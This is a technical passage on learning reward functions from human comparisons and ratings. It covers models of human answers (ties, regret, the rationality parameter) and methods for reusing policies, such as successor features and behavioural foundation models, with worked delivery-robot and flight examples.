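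In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Danqing Shi (2026) criticizes researchers for often treating interface design as an implementation detail, and compares six interfaces for collecting human feedback. People use these interfaces to judge video clips, states, groups of behaviours or pieces of text. They never compare complete reward functions, so designers of discrete queries have little to copy directly. A 2017 interface for comparing clips did have a useful "can't tell" option, though. Without that option, a designer who can't decide between two kinds of bad behaviour has to pick one, and the program will treat her pick as a preference.

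## How people's answers depart from the assumed model

The choice formula assumes that Alice judges the total value of each option and that her β stays the same for every question. People may judge something else, and they may answer some questions more carefully than others. If the program doesn't account for these differences, they will distort the reward function it learns.

### Options that are nearly tied

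Questions that split the possibilities evenly, such as those volume removal favours, often give the designer options that are almost equally good. In the user study by Bıyık and colleagues, participants said after every question whether they could tell the options apart. Volume removal produced several questions where they couldn't, while information gain avoided the problem. The difference was statistically significant in the two simulated tasks.

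Forcing the designer to choose between two nearly equal candidates does little harm if she picks at random and the program's model assumes she does, but it does more harm if she breaks ties by habit. Suppose n is 2.5, so Alice gains only 50 cents by taking the 8-dollar day flight over the 6-dollar night flight. If she can't feel a difference that small and always takes the cheaper ticket when in doubt, the program infers that n is probably below 2.

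An "about equal" button gives her another way to answer. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive:

probability of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (V(A) − V(B))))

The probability of picking B has the same form, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". When δ = 0, the probability of "about equal" is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary one with β = 1. The table shows Alice's answers for δ = 1, the value used in most of the simulations.

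| Dollars she would pay to avoid a night flight (n) | Picks night flight | "About equal" | Picks day flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

An answer of "about equal" is over four times as likely if n is 2 as if n is 5, so the program can infer that n is probably close to 2. A forced choice mainly shows whether n is above or below 2.

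Simulated users with the "about equal" button gave fewer wrong answers. To find out whether that was the only benefit, Bıyık and colleagues ran the simulations again and threw the "about equal" answers away. The program learned more slowly in three of the four tasks, so those answers were useful too. The button also helped when the program didn't know each user's threshold. However, the real participants in the study never had the button, so these results don't show how people would use it, or whether some would press it to avoid thinking.

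Another remedy is to ask simpler questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain. The penalty is smallest when the options differ much more on one feature than on any other. They tested this only in simulation too.

Being unsure is different from finding two options equally good. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) gave people both "same" and "can't tell" as possible answers. They counted "same" as half a vote for each option and discarded "can't tell", though they note that a program might learn something from it, such as which kinds of question to avoid.

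### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Programs that learn from short clips of behaviour usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by the regret of a clip, which is the value lost because its actions were not the best available. When chance plays no part,

regret of a clip = value of its first state − (reward during the clip + value of its last state)

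Here the value of a state is the reward the agent can still collect from there if it acts optimally. Suppose the delivery robot is 5 steps from its destination and loses 1 point for each step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away.

| | Towards | Away |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | −5 | −5 |
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 |
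| Value of the last state | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

By total reward the clips are equal, but most people would surely prefer the first.

To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game. A van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and pays 1 or 2 dollars for most moves. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game or seemed inattentive, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained. The loss in the table measures how badly each model predicted these answers. The last column shows the same loss as the probability that the model typically assigned to the answer people chose.

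| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's answers better than the total-reward model, but neither came close to predicting them reliably. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but the regret model succeeded more often with fewer. Knox and colleagues collected a second round of comparisons solely to improve the total-reward model's performance, which was worse than random driving without them.

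One weakness of the total-reward model is that comparisons between clips of the same length can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step, because the constant raises both totals equally and changes no answer. A penalty of 1 point per step and a bonus of 1 point per step therefore fit the answers equally well, but with the bonus, the robot earns the most reward by never reaching its goal.

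*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the program models them as judging by total reward. The program then learns how far each action falls short of the best one, and uses that as the reward. In the example, it would learn 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away, when the true reward for every step is −1. The robot would still take the right route in this park, but if the destination moved, a reward learned separately for each step would keep favouring the old direction.

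The error can also distort a single weight. Suppose the designer's true weights are −1 per step and an additional −1 per step on grass, which gives trying the gate a lower expected total than keeping to the path. She compares a run that found the gate open (6 steps, 4 of them on grass) with a run along the path (11 steps). The gate run has the higher total, −10 against −11, but she prefers the path if she judges the decision to try the gate rather than its outcome. A program that is given the per-step weight and models her as comparing totals will infer that the additional penalty per step on grass is at least 1.25 points, when it is actually 1.

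With the right model, the same answer would show that the gate isn't worth trying, which the designer can't reveal by ranking single runs by their totals. When no chance is involved, the two models make the same predictions about complete runs from the same starting point, so Alice's answers about flights are unaffected. The regret model takes more computation, because the program must compute the best achievable value under each candidate reward function.

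### Teaching people to fit the model

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with a similar delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some participants the total reward or the regret of each clip and taught others to calculate one of these. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

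| Change | Target model | People (changed / control) | Answers fit the model better? | Better reward function learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Total reward | 39 / 42 | yes | yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | yes | yes |
| Training | Total reward | 10 / 10 | yes | no |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | yes | yes |
| Training in a different game | Total reward | 10 / 10 | yes | yes |
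| Training in a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | no | yes |
| New question | Total reward | 9 / 9 | yes | yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | not significantly | yes |

The numbers had a clear effect when they were shown, but the program can't show them in practice because it would already need to know the true reward function. The other groups were small, and the researchers judged the last column from graphs instead of testing it statistically.

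Rewording the question is the easiest of these changes, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with chance events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up as well as what it earned. The answers moved significantly towards the regret model, with no significant shift towards the intended one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. These participants reported significantly more difficulty concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. But even without training, people's answers in the new game fitted the regret model more closely than trained people's answers fitted the total-reward model. Adopting the regret model may therefore be easier than training people to ignore the quality of decisions.

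### When β is wrong

Even if people judge the right thing, their reliability varies. Suppose n is really 0 and Alice's real β is 0.5. As before, the program assigns equal probability to n = 3 and n = 0, and Alice chooses between the 6-dollar night flight and the 8-dollar day flight, each with one stop. She answers twice, considering the question afresh each time. The correct answer is the night flight.

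| Her two answers | How often this happens | Probability that n is 0, assuming β = 0.5 | Probability that n is 0, assuming β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 53% | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| One correct, one wrong | 39% | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Both wrong | 7% | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

If β is set too high, a single wrong answer leads the program to assign an 86% probability to n being 3, even though the designer also gave the correct answer once. A high β assumes that the designer would hardly ever make such a mistake, so the program treats it as strong evidence against the true value. Setting β too low mainly increases the number of answers the program needs to reach high confidence.

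Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove more general versions of both points. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains one of the best explanations of her answers whatever β the program assumes. If she errs, the probability the program gives her answer under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise assuming a low β when there is no good estimate of it.

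A program can estimate β, which measures how reliably a person answers, by giving her a known reward function, asking her to answer as if it were her own, and finding the β that best explains her answers. In simulations, this worked much better than a default of 1 when people were very unreliable, and almost as well as knowing their real β. It also helped when simulated people had systematic biases, and in a study with real people. The simulations used 20 answers for calibration and only 5 to learn the reward function, so calibration might take a real designer longer than the task itself. She may also follow someone else's wishes less reliably than her own.

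A β fitted to one kind of feedback may be wrong for another, since demonstrating a task can be much harder than comparing two runs. The value of β also affects which kind of feedback the program should ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and set β separately for every answer. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias affected the answer, and the program calculates

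β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to 0.5, and k sets how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, for example, an answer with D = 0.1 has a β of 0.98, while one with D = 0.9 has a β of 0.02 and hardly counts.

Earlier methods adjusted β for the whole question, using signals such as clicks or the time a person spent on it. Horter and colleagues object that this also discards good answers to difficult questions. One of their examples is a famous puzzle about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which can't be true. Someone who avoids this mistake has given an especially useful answer, so that person's β should be high.

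They tested the method on two collections of such puzzles, with labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Language models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than those trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But the researchers constructed the labels themselves, and the puzzles have correct answers that a language model can check. Alice's dislike of night flights is neither correct nor incorrect, and a judge that treated it as irrational would remove the preference the program is trying to learn.

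The damage a wrong model does depends on the error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that small biases chosen to be as harmful as possible can make the learned reward function arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models should lead to better results.

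*Human irrationality* (2021) looks at programs that learn by watching people act. In its simulations, people's biases did much less harm than the program's assumption that they had none beyond random error. For example, a short-sighted simulated person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes she saw both will infer that the larger one isn't worth much to her. If the program is given how far ahead she can see, it can avoid this error.

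### Contradictions and changing standards

Suppose Alice prefers a night flight to a day flight, the day flight to one with two stops, and the two-stop flight to the night flight. No reward function can fit all three preferences, so the program has to treat at least one answer as a mistake. It can't tell which, and Alice may not have made a mistake, since she may have thought about price in one question and comfort in another. To encourage consistent answers, Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features in plain language before the first question, but they didn't test whether this helped.

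Preferences can also change during the questioning, especially when the designer is still learning what the agent can do. The usual update gives early and late answers equal weight. If n falls from 4 to 1 while Alice answers, the program may settle on a value in between that never matched her wishes. The software library by Bıyık and colleagues assumes a fixed reward function, though they planned to add a method for reward functions that change.

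*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes a method in which people rate one run at a time and which allows for their standards shifting. Early in training, when most runs are poor, people can use several grades of "bad". As the agent improves, the program merges these into one low grade and adds new grades at the top. Shifting standards affect comparisons less, because the designer judges both runs by the standard she has at that moment, but a comparison can't record that both runs are terrible.

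People may answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They also cite evidence that people interpret the same instructions differently. If several people share the work of answering a batch of questions, a program that assumes they all have the same wishes will treat real disagreement as error.

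### What CRED's user study measured

CRED designs both the environment and the trajectories for each question. Tung and colleagues tested it with 25 people from a university campus, who each answered six questions per task. In the coffee task, participants had to prefer routes that avoided electronics. In the delivery task, they had to prefer routes that avoided asphalt, knowing that grass might use more energy. They compared CRED with planning for the average weights and with random trajectories in random environments.

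The first two rows of the table give the median correlation between the learned reward and the one the researchers had in mind. Participants also rated their workload and, from 1 to 7, how easy it was to choose.

| Median result | CRED | Average weights | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Correlation, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
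| Ease of choosing | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

CRED's advantages were statistically significant, except for its advantage in correlation over the random method on the coffee task. That task had a few outliers, possibly because some participants didn't follow the instructions.

Since Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, the study measured how well people can apply a given preference rather than express their own. The correlation also depends on how the researchers turned their instructions into numbers. They gave asphalt a weight of −5, grass −2 and path length −1, but "avoid asphalt" would fit many other weights. Six questions are too few to reveal much about fatigue or drift.

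The study is still useful because random trajectories did clearly worse than CRED with real people, though they had done about as well in the simulated delivery task. The two tests used different numbers of questions, which may explain part of the gap. But a simulated user can calculate the value of a confusing route as easily as a simple one, so simulations can't measure how much confusing questions harm the results.

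### Testing on simulated people

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated designers. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviewed 45 studies of preference learning published from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. Of those that did, only 41% included non-experts, or at most nine of the 45 studies.

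Simulated designers, like the one in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments, usually answer according to the same formula that the program uses to interpret their answers. Tests with them can't show whether real people follow that formula, because the simulation makes the program's assumptions true. Such tests may also favour the wrong method, as the random trajectories in the CRED simulations suggest.

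Simulation is useful because it isolates the algorithm. If a method fails when its assumptions hold exactly, it has a flaw that better human data are unlikely to fix. Knox and colleagues used simulated answers before turning to real ones. They created 100 versions of the delivery game and let each model learn from answers it had generated. The regret model did better at every number of answers tested, so its advantage doesn't depend only on describing people more accurately. Running 100 games with many different amounts of data would have required a huge number of human answers. Researchers also rarely know the true reward function of real people, so Knox and colleagues, like Tung and colleagues, had to tell participants what to want.

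Results from simulated answers sometimes hold for human answers too. The paper that reviewed the 45 studies also tested its own method with 16 people, who gave 40 or 48 answers per task. The method beat an established alternative in both tasks, and in one it worked about as well with human answers as with simulated ones. Both tasks, though, involved balancing or swinging up a simple pole, where it's fairly obvious which of two attempts is better.

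A tougher simulation would generate the answers with one model and interpret them with another. Ghosal and colleagues did this when they gave simulated people systematic biases and had the program assume only random error. Mindermann and colleagues could have done the same by simulating designers who overlook night flights, judge decisions instead of outcomes, or become careless after ten questions. This would show which of these errors the method can tolerate, though not which ones real designers make.

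## Planning for every candidate and reusing the work

Whether a person or a simulation answers a discrete query, the program must plan to work out how an agent would behave under each reward function in the query. Planning takes a fraction of a second on a small grid, but a simulated robot may need millions of training steps, and the program may evaluate thousands of reward functions before it presents a single query.

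### Where the program has to plan

The choice formula contains V(w), the true value of the policy that candidate w leads to, so the program can't interpret an answer until it has found that policy. If it chooses queries by information gain, it needs policies before it asks anything, because it applies the formula to every query it considers. It also needs policies to show the designer the resulting behaviour, and at the end the agent needs a policy for the learned reward function.

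In ordinary inverse reward design, the formula alone takes a lot of computation because it has a term for every proxy the designer could have written. When Mindermann and colleagues compared small queries with the full choice among all candidates, they had to cut the candidates from a million to 10,000 to make the full choice feasible. The formula for a query of five candidates has only five terms, but choosing a good query again takes a lot of computation.

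Their program draws its options from a pool of 100 reward functions, which form 4,950 possible pairs and about 75 million possible sets of five. To build a set of five greedily, it scores 99 pairs, 98 sets of three, 97 of four and 96 of five. The total is 390 sets, within the method's general limit of 100 × 5 = 500. Those sets contain 1,360 options, counting repeats, so a program that planned afresh for each option would need 1,360 policies to choose one question.

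| Method of choosing | Sets to score | Policies if the program plans afresh each time | Policies if it stores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,950 | 9,900 | 100 |
| Every set of five | 75,287,520 | about 376 million | 100 |
| Greedy set of five | 390 | 1,360 | 100 |

All of these sets draw on the same 100 functions, so Mindermann and colleagues plan once for each function before the first question and save a sample of the trajectories. The program then never has to plan while the designer is waiting.

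### Scoring stored behaviour

The program can reuse the policies because the true reward function affects only how good the agent's behaviour is, and not what a given candidate makes the agent do. Once the program has computed that a query leads to either the 6-dollar night flight or the 8-dollar day flight, it can score both flights for any amount that Alice might pay to avoid a night flight, without planning again.

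With 20 features, scoring one policy under one possible true reward function takes 20 multiplications. Scoring 100 policies under a million functions takes 2 billion, which a graphics processor can do quickly. To choose a query, Mindermann and colleagues estimate the information gain from 5,000 functions drawn from the posterior, so greedily building a query of five candidates requires about 7 million scores. They note that far fewer samples also work well.

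Feature counts are enough for these calculations only if the true reward function is linear. Suppose Alice minds night flights only when they also have a stop. If half of an agent's flights are at night and half have a stop, the feature counts are the same whether all the night flights have a stop or none do. The saved trajectories record which flights have both, so the program could learn a true reward function with hundreds of products of features from queries about linear reward functions.

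### What a small pool leaves out

Because many candidates lead to the same policy, a random pool of 100 can stand in for a million, as long as it doesn't miss too many behaviours. It will probably include the common behaviours but miss many of the rare ones. If a behaviour is optimal for 5% of all candidates, the chance that 100 random draws miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The chance rises to 37% for a behaviour that is optimal for 1% of candidates, and to 90% for one that is optimal for 0.1%.

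Losing a behaviour limits which comparisons the program can offer the designer, but the posterior still covers all million reward functions. The loss matters when only a rare behaviour would distinguish between the functions that remain plausible. The program could then add a few new functions to the pool and plan a policy for each. Mindermann and colleagues kept the same pool throughout and still reached low regret in their two small tasks.

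### Sliders and new environments

Feature queries can't rely on the pool, because the fixed weights may take any value. With the parameters that Mindermann and colleagues report, the program builds a query with one free weight by trying each of 20 features as the free one. For each feature, it tries 20 random settings of the other weights and then makes 20 adjustments, giving 40 settings. Each setting needs a policy for each of 9 values of the free weight, so one question requires roughly 20 × 40 × 9 = 7,200 policies.

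The adjustments also need a planner whose policy changes smoothly with the weights. In ordinary value iteration, a small change in a weight often has no effect on the policy until the best action suddenly switches, so the program can't calculate which direction to move in. Mindermann and colleagues use soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth approximation, so the program can calculate how each adjustment affects the information gain. Mindermann and colleagues say random search works reasonably well without such a planner, but it still requires a policy for every setting it tries.

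This took a few seconds per query because the grid was small. With 100 cells, 4 directions and 20 sweeps, one policy requires about 8,000 simple updates, so 7,200 policies require about 58 million. A larger state space or a planner that learns by trial and error would make the same search far slower.

Each stored policy is also tied to one environment, so a pool of 100 reward functions in a batch of 10 environments needs 1,000 policies, and the next batch needs another 1,000. Liampas, who extended the method to batches, left out feature queries for performance reasons. He groups environments into batches partly because selecting queries and retraining the agent for each new environment would take too much computation.

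Computing the information gain more selectively can reduce the work. Bajgar and colleagues, whose program chooses where an expert should start a demonstration, sample reward functions from the posterior and simulate how an expert would act under each. The computation grows quickly with the number of states. They reduced it by starting with a few simulations from each starting point and adding more where the gain looked high or uncertain. This needed about half as many simulations to match the results of spreading them evenly, but it still required a policy under each sampled reward function.

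### When planning means training

Most robots have too many states to sweep through, so each policy has to come from reinforcement learning. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of how much training this takes. In its system, called RDA, a model that handles both text and images writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy with each, and the model then examines the resulting behaviour and revises the best function. This continues for five rounds. The last column of the table shows the same training budget applied to a pool of 100 candidates.

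| Tasks | Candidates per round | Steps per candidate | Steps in five rounds | Steps for a pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm at a table | 4 | 50 million | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| Humanoid robot | 8 | 10 million | 400 million | 1 billion |

A stored pool would therefore take 2.5 to 5 times as much training as one run of RDA. That is a lot of computation, but it is feasible, especially since the training runs don't depend on each other and can all finish before the designer starts answering questions. Feature queries are much less practical, because each question would require training 7,200 policies, which would take 72 billion steps at the humanoid budget.

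Using fewer candidates reduces training but can lead to worse results. In a further test, Lee and colleagues varied the number of candidates per round, and the success rate was 0.20 with one, 0.51 with two and 1.0 with eight. They list the full training run for each candidate as a limitation of RDA. RDA can save some work by starting each round from the best policy of the previous one, but adding this step to the older system Eureka raised its success rate only from 0.50 to 0.55. For discrete queries, starting every candidate from the same policy might also make the options too similar, since the designer is meant to compare different behaviours.

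Muslimani and colleagues left most existing reward-design tools out of their Lunar Lander study, including those based on language models, because the training would have taken too long for an interactive session. Their 11 participants adjusted the weights more than 500 times. The researchers trained five agents with each participant's final reward function to evaluate it, for a total of 55. Training five after every adjustment would have required more than 2,500 agents.

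A program can also avoid planning for the candidates altogether. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes one that builds its questions from recorded trajectories, learns a distribution over reward functions from the answers, and only then trains a policy on the recorded data. The drawback is that its questions can't show the designer what a particular reward function would make an agent do. The paper also reports that in many standard benchmarks even a trivial reward function led to good behaviour, so success on those benchmarks is weak evidence that a program learned the right one.

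### Successor features

A program that does plan can get more out of each policy. The feature counts of a policy give its expected totals from the start of a run. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, store such totals for every state and every possible next action. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. For a linear reward function, the value of that action is again a weighted sum:

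Q(s, a) = weight 1 × ψ₁(s, a) + weight 2 × ψ₂(s, a) + …

The program can learn ψ with ordinary reinforcement learning by treating each feature as a reward. If the weights change, ψ stays the same and the program only has to recalculate the sum.

Knowing how well old policies do under new weights is useful, but the program can also combine them into a better one. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent looks at every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

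action in state s = the a for which the largest of Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a), … is highest

Here Q₁ is the value of taking this action and then following the first stored policy, Q₂ is the value if the agent follows the second instead, and so on. If these values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state, and sometimes better than all of them.

Suppose the delivery robot has to pass a lawn and then a row of puddles. It can cross either one in 4 steps or go round it in 7, and it can't switch routes halfway. The program has stored two policies. Policy A comes from a reward function that penalises puddles but not grass, so it crosses the lawn and goes round the puddles. Policy B comes from one that penalises grass but not puddles, so it goes round the lawn and crosses the puddles. A new candidate has a weight of −1 on each step, −1 on each step on grass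 and −1 on each step in a puddle. The table shows the robot's options at the lawn, without discounting.

| Move at the lawn | Policy followed afterwards | Steps | On grass | In puddles | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | A | 11 | 4 | 0 | −15 |
| Cross | B | 8 | 4 | 4 | −16 |
| Go round | A | 14 | 0 | 0 | −14 |
| Go round | B | 11 | 0 | 4 | −15 |

The best value is −14, so the robot goes round the lawn. At the puddles it compares its options again and goes round them too. Each stored policy would have scored −15. The combined policy scores −14, the best possible here, and the program found it without new planning.

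The result won't always be optimal, because each value assumes that the agent goes back to one of the stored policies after its next action. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on the loss:

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (φ × distance + ε)

The discount factor γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The symbol φ is the largest size of the feature list at a single step, ε is the error in the stored values, and the distance is from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the program has a policy. A new candidate that resembles an old one will get a good policy, but the guarantee can be very weak. In the example, the distance is 1 and φ is about 1.4, so with a discount factor of 0.9 and no errors the formula allows a loss of 28 points, twice the penalty for the whole trip.

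Barreto and colleagues suggest using the distance to decide which policies to keep, for instance by adding a policy only if its weights are far enough from those of every policy already kept. But with many features, the space of weights is too large to cover closely. Two settings for each of 20 weights already make about a million combinations.

They tested the method on a series of 250 navigation tasks, in which an agent collected good objects and avoided bad ones while the value of each type kept changing. The agent collected more than twice as much reward per task as one using an earlier method of reusing policies, which in turn collected about twice as much as one using ordinary learning. In a second test, a simulated robot arm trained to reach 4 targets also improved at reaching 8 others it had never practised. These tests measured how well agents adapt to new rewards, and did not involve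 anyone comparing reward functions.

A combined policy doesn't have to be optimal to be useful in a query, as long as the designer judges the behaviour she sees and the program measures that policy's feature counts correctly. These counts aren't in the store, so the program has to run the policy repeatedly to measure them, but that takes much less work than training. But any loss in the agent's final policy is regret, so that policy may deserve a full training run.

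All of this assumes that the reward functions are weighted sums of the features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to other reward functions. It also shows that complete reward functions can serve as features. A program could use some of its candidates as features and then score every policy under any weighted average of them.

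### One policy that takes the weights as an input

A program can train a single neural network that receives the reward weights along with the state, instead of storing many policies. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated characters and robots that imitate recorded movements. The reward has seven parts, such as matching joint positions, matching velocities and moving smoothly. The program picks random weights for each training episode, and the network learns to act well under them. The network predicts the total for each part separately, so the same prediction can be used with any weighting.

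After training, a user can change the weights and immediately see the new behaviour. Alegre and colleagues used this to adjust a physical robot, where smoothness usually needs much more weight than in simulation. This is close to the sliders that Mindermann and colleagues imagined, and it would let a program build feature queries without a separate training run for each slider position.

The drawback is that one network has to learn every trade-off, and it gets much more training on some than on others. In AMOR the weights are never negative and always add up to 1, and all such combinations are equally likely in training. With seven weights, one of them exceeds 0.5 in about 11% of episodes, but exceeds 0.9 in only about 7 in a million. If the designer cares about almost nothing except smoothness, the network has to extrapolate from more balanced cases. The rule against negative weights also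 excludes some questions. A program that trained Alice's agent this way, with a penalty for night flights as one of the parts, couldn't offer a reward function that favours night flights.

### Policies for rewards that nobody listed

AMOR's designers had to choose the seven parts before training. Zero-shot reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this by preparing an agent for reward functions that nobody has written yet. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent that learns from data without rewards in one fixed environment and can then immediately produce approximately optimal policies for a broad family of reward functions.

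A leading method uses forward-backward representations. It builds on a simple fact about value: if the program knows how much discounted time a policy will spend in each state, it can multiply each amount by the reward in that state and add up the results. A table of these times would be enormous, so the method compresses it into two learned functions:

expected time in state s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × how common s′ is in the training data

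B(s′) is a list of numbers that describes the state s′, and F(s, a, z) is a list of the same length that describes where the agent is heading if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. The dot means that the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The policy's label z is also a list of numbers, and it doubles as a description of the task. To find it for a new reward function r, the program takes many stored states and calculates

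z = average of r(s) × B(s)

The agent then picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Planning for a new candidate thus amounts to taking an average. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simpler versions may need a compute-intensive search for the right policy for each new reward function. Using z for both the policy and the task avoids that search.

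Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a real humanoid robot in *BFM-Zero*. They trained the model in simulation, using recordings of human movement as a guide. The robot can then follow a reward function, reach a pose or imitate a movement without further training. The table shows the average score on tasks specified by reward functions.

| Test conditions | Average score |
|---|---|
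| Ideal version: full information about the robot's state, fixed physics | 299.3 |
| Deployable version, varied physics | 221.9 |
| Deployable version, varied physics, different simulator | 207.3 |

The score fell by 26% under more realistic conditions and by 31% when the simulator changed too. When the immediate result isn't good enough, the program can search for a better z by trying variations in the simulator. Li and colleagues did this for poses and movements in only a few episodes.

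Their training also rewards humanlike movement and penalises actions that could damage the robot. These terms still influence the policy whatever reward function the user supplies later. That makes sense for a machine that can break, but the robot may look careful even when the candidate reward function has no term for care. In a query, this would hide the kind of omission the designer is supposed to notice.

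Compression also loses information, since two reward functions with the same z lead to the same behaviour even if they differ in ways that matter to the designer. States missing from the stored data contribute nothing to z, so a penalty for lava has no effect if the data contains no lava. Learning F and B is also difficult. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) attributes some of this difficulty to repeatedly updating estimates using other estimates. Its simpler method learns to describe states by predicting the next one, with an extra term that stops all the descriptions from becoming alike, and gets competitive results. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that biased value estimates can reduce a policy to imitating the recorded behaviour, and gets better results with more expressive networks for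 F and B.

A designer's comparisons can also determine z directly. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, describe each recorded clip by the average of B over its steps. If b₁ and b₂ are the descriptions of two clips, the model of the designer's answer is, in its simplest form,

probability of preferring clip 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−z · (b₁ − b₂)))

This is the familiar choice formula, with learned features replacing price and stops, and z replacing the weights. The program looks for the z that best explains the answers. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbours, and z usually has no more than a few hundred entries. Yang and colleagues also tried the more obvious method, learning a reward function from the comparisons and then converting it into z. On two simulated walking tasks, this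 led to much lower returns than using the true rewards.

Searching for z alone sometimes fails because the model learned F and B without information about which tasks would come up. The best z can then lie far from the descriptions of all the clips, in a region where the policy may be poor. Yang and colleagues therefore use the comparisons to adjust F and B as well. The full method did better than earlier ways of learning from recorded data and comparisons, often with substantially fewer answers, and it still performed well when some answers were wrong. However, it is less suited to active questioning because it produces a single z instead of a posterior, so it can't calculate information gain without further work, and because a designer who wants to set a weight by hand can't interpret the learned features.

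### Sampling values instead of rewards

Stored policies remove repeated planning only when the model of the designer uses just the values of the options. Some models also require the best achievable value under each possible true reward function, so the program has to plan again for every such function it tests. This happens when a program learns from demonstrations, because it has to judge how good each of the expert's actions was compared with the alternatives. It also happens when people judge clips by regret.

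Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by working backwards. Earlier programs proposed a reward function, planned to find the best achievable value of every action, and then checked how well these values explained the demonstrations. The new method, ValueWalk, proposes the values and calculates the rewards that would produce them:

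reward for action a in state s = Q(s, a) − γ × expected best Q in the next state

Suppose the best total the delivery robot can still collect is −5 where it stands and −4 after one step towards its destination. Without discounting, the reward for that step must be −5 − (−4) = −1. This takes one subtraction, whereas computing the values from the rewards can take many sweeps through all the states. The program uses the values to judge how likely the demonstrations are and the rewards to judge how well they fit the prior, then accepts or rejects the values and rewards together. Bajgar and colleagues prove that this still samples from the correct posterior over rewards.

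The table compares ValueWalk with an earlier method, PolicyWalk, on square grids. It gives the seconds each method needed to produce the equivalent of one independent sample from the posterior. The middle row is a version of PolicyWalk that uses ValueWalk's efficient sampling technique but still plans at every step.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
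| PolicyWalk with better sampling | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original. Much of that gain came from better sampling, and working backwards contributed a further factor of 24. At these speeds, a thousand samples would take about 13 minutes instead of almost three days.

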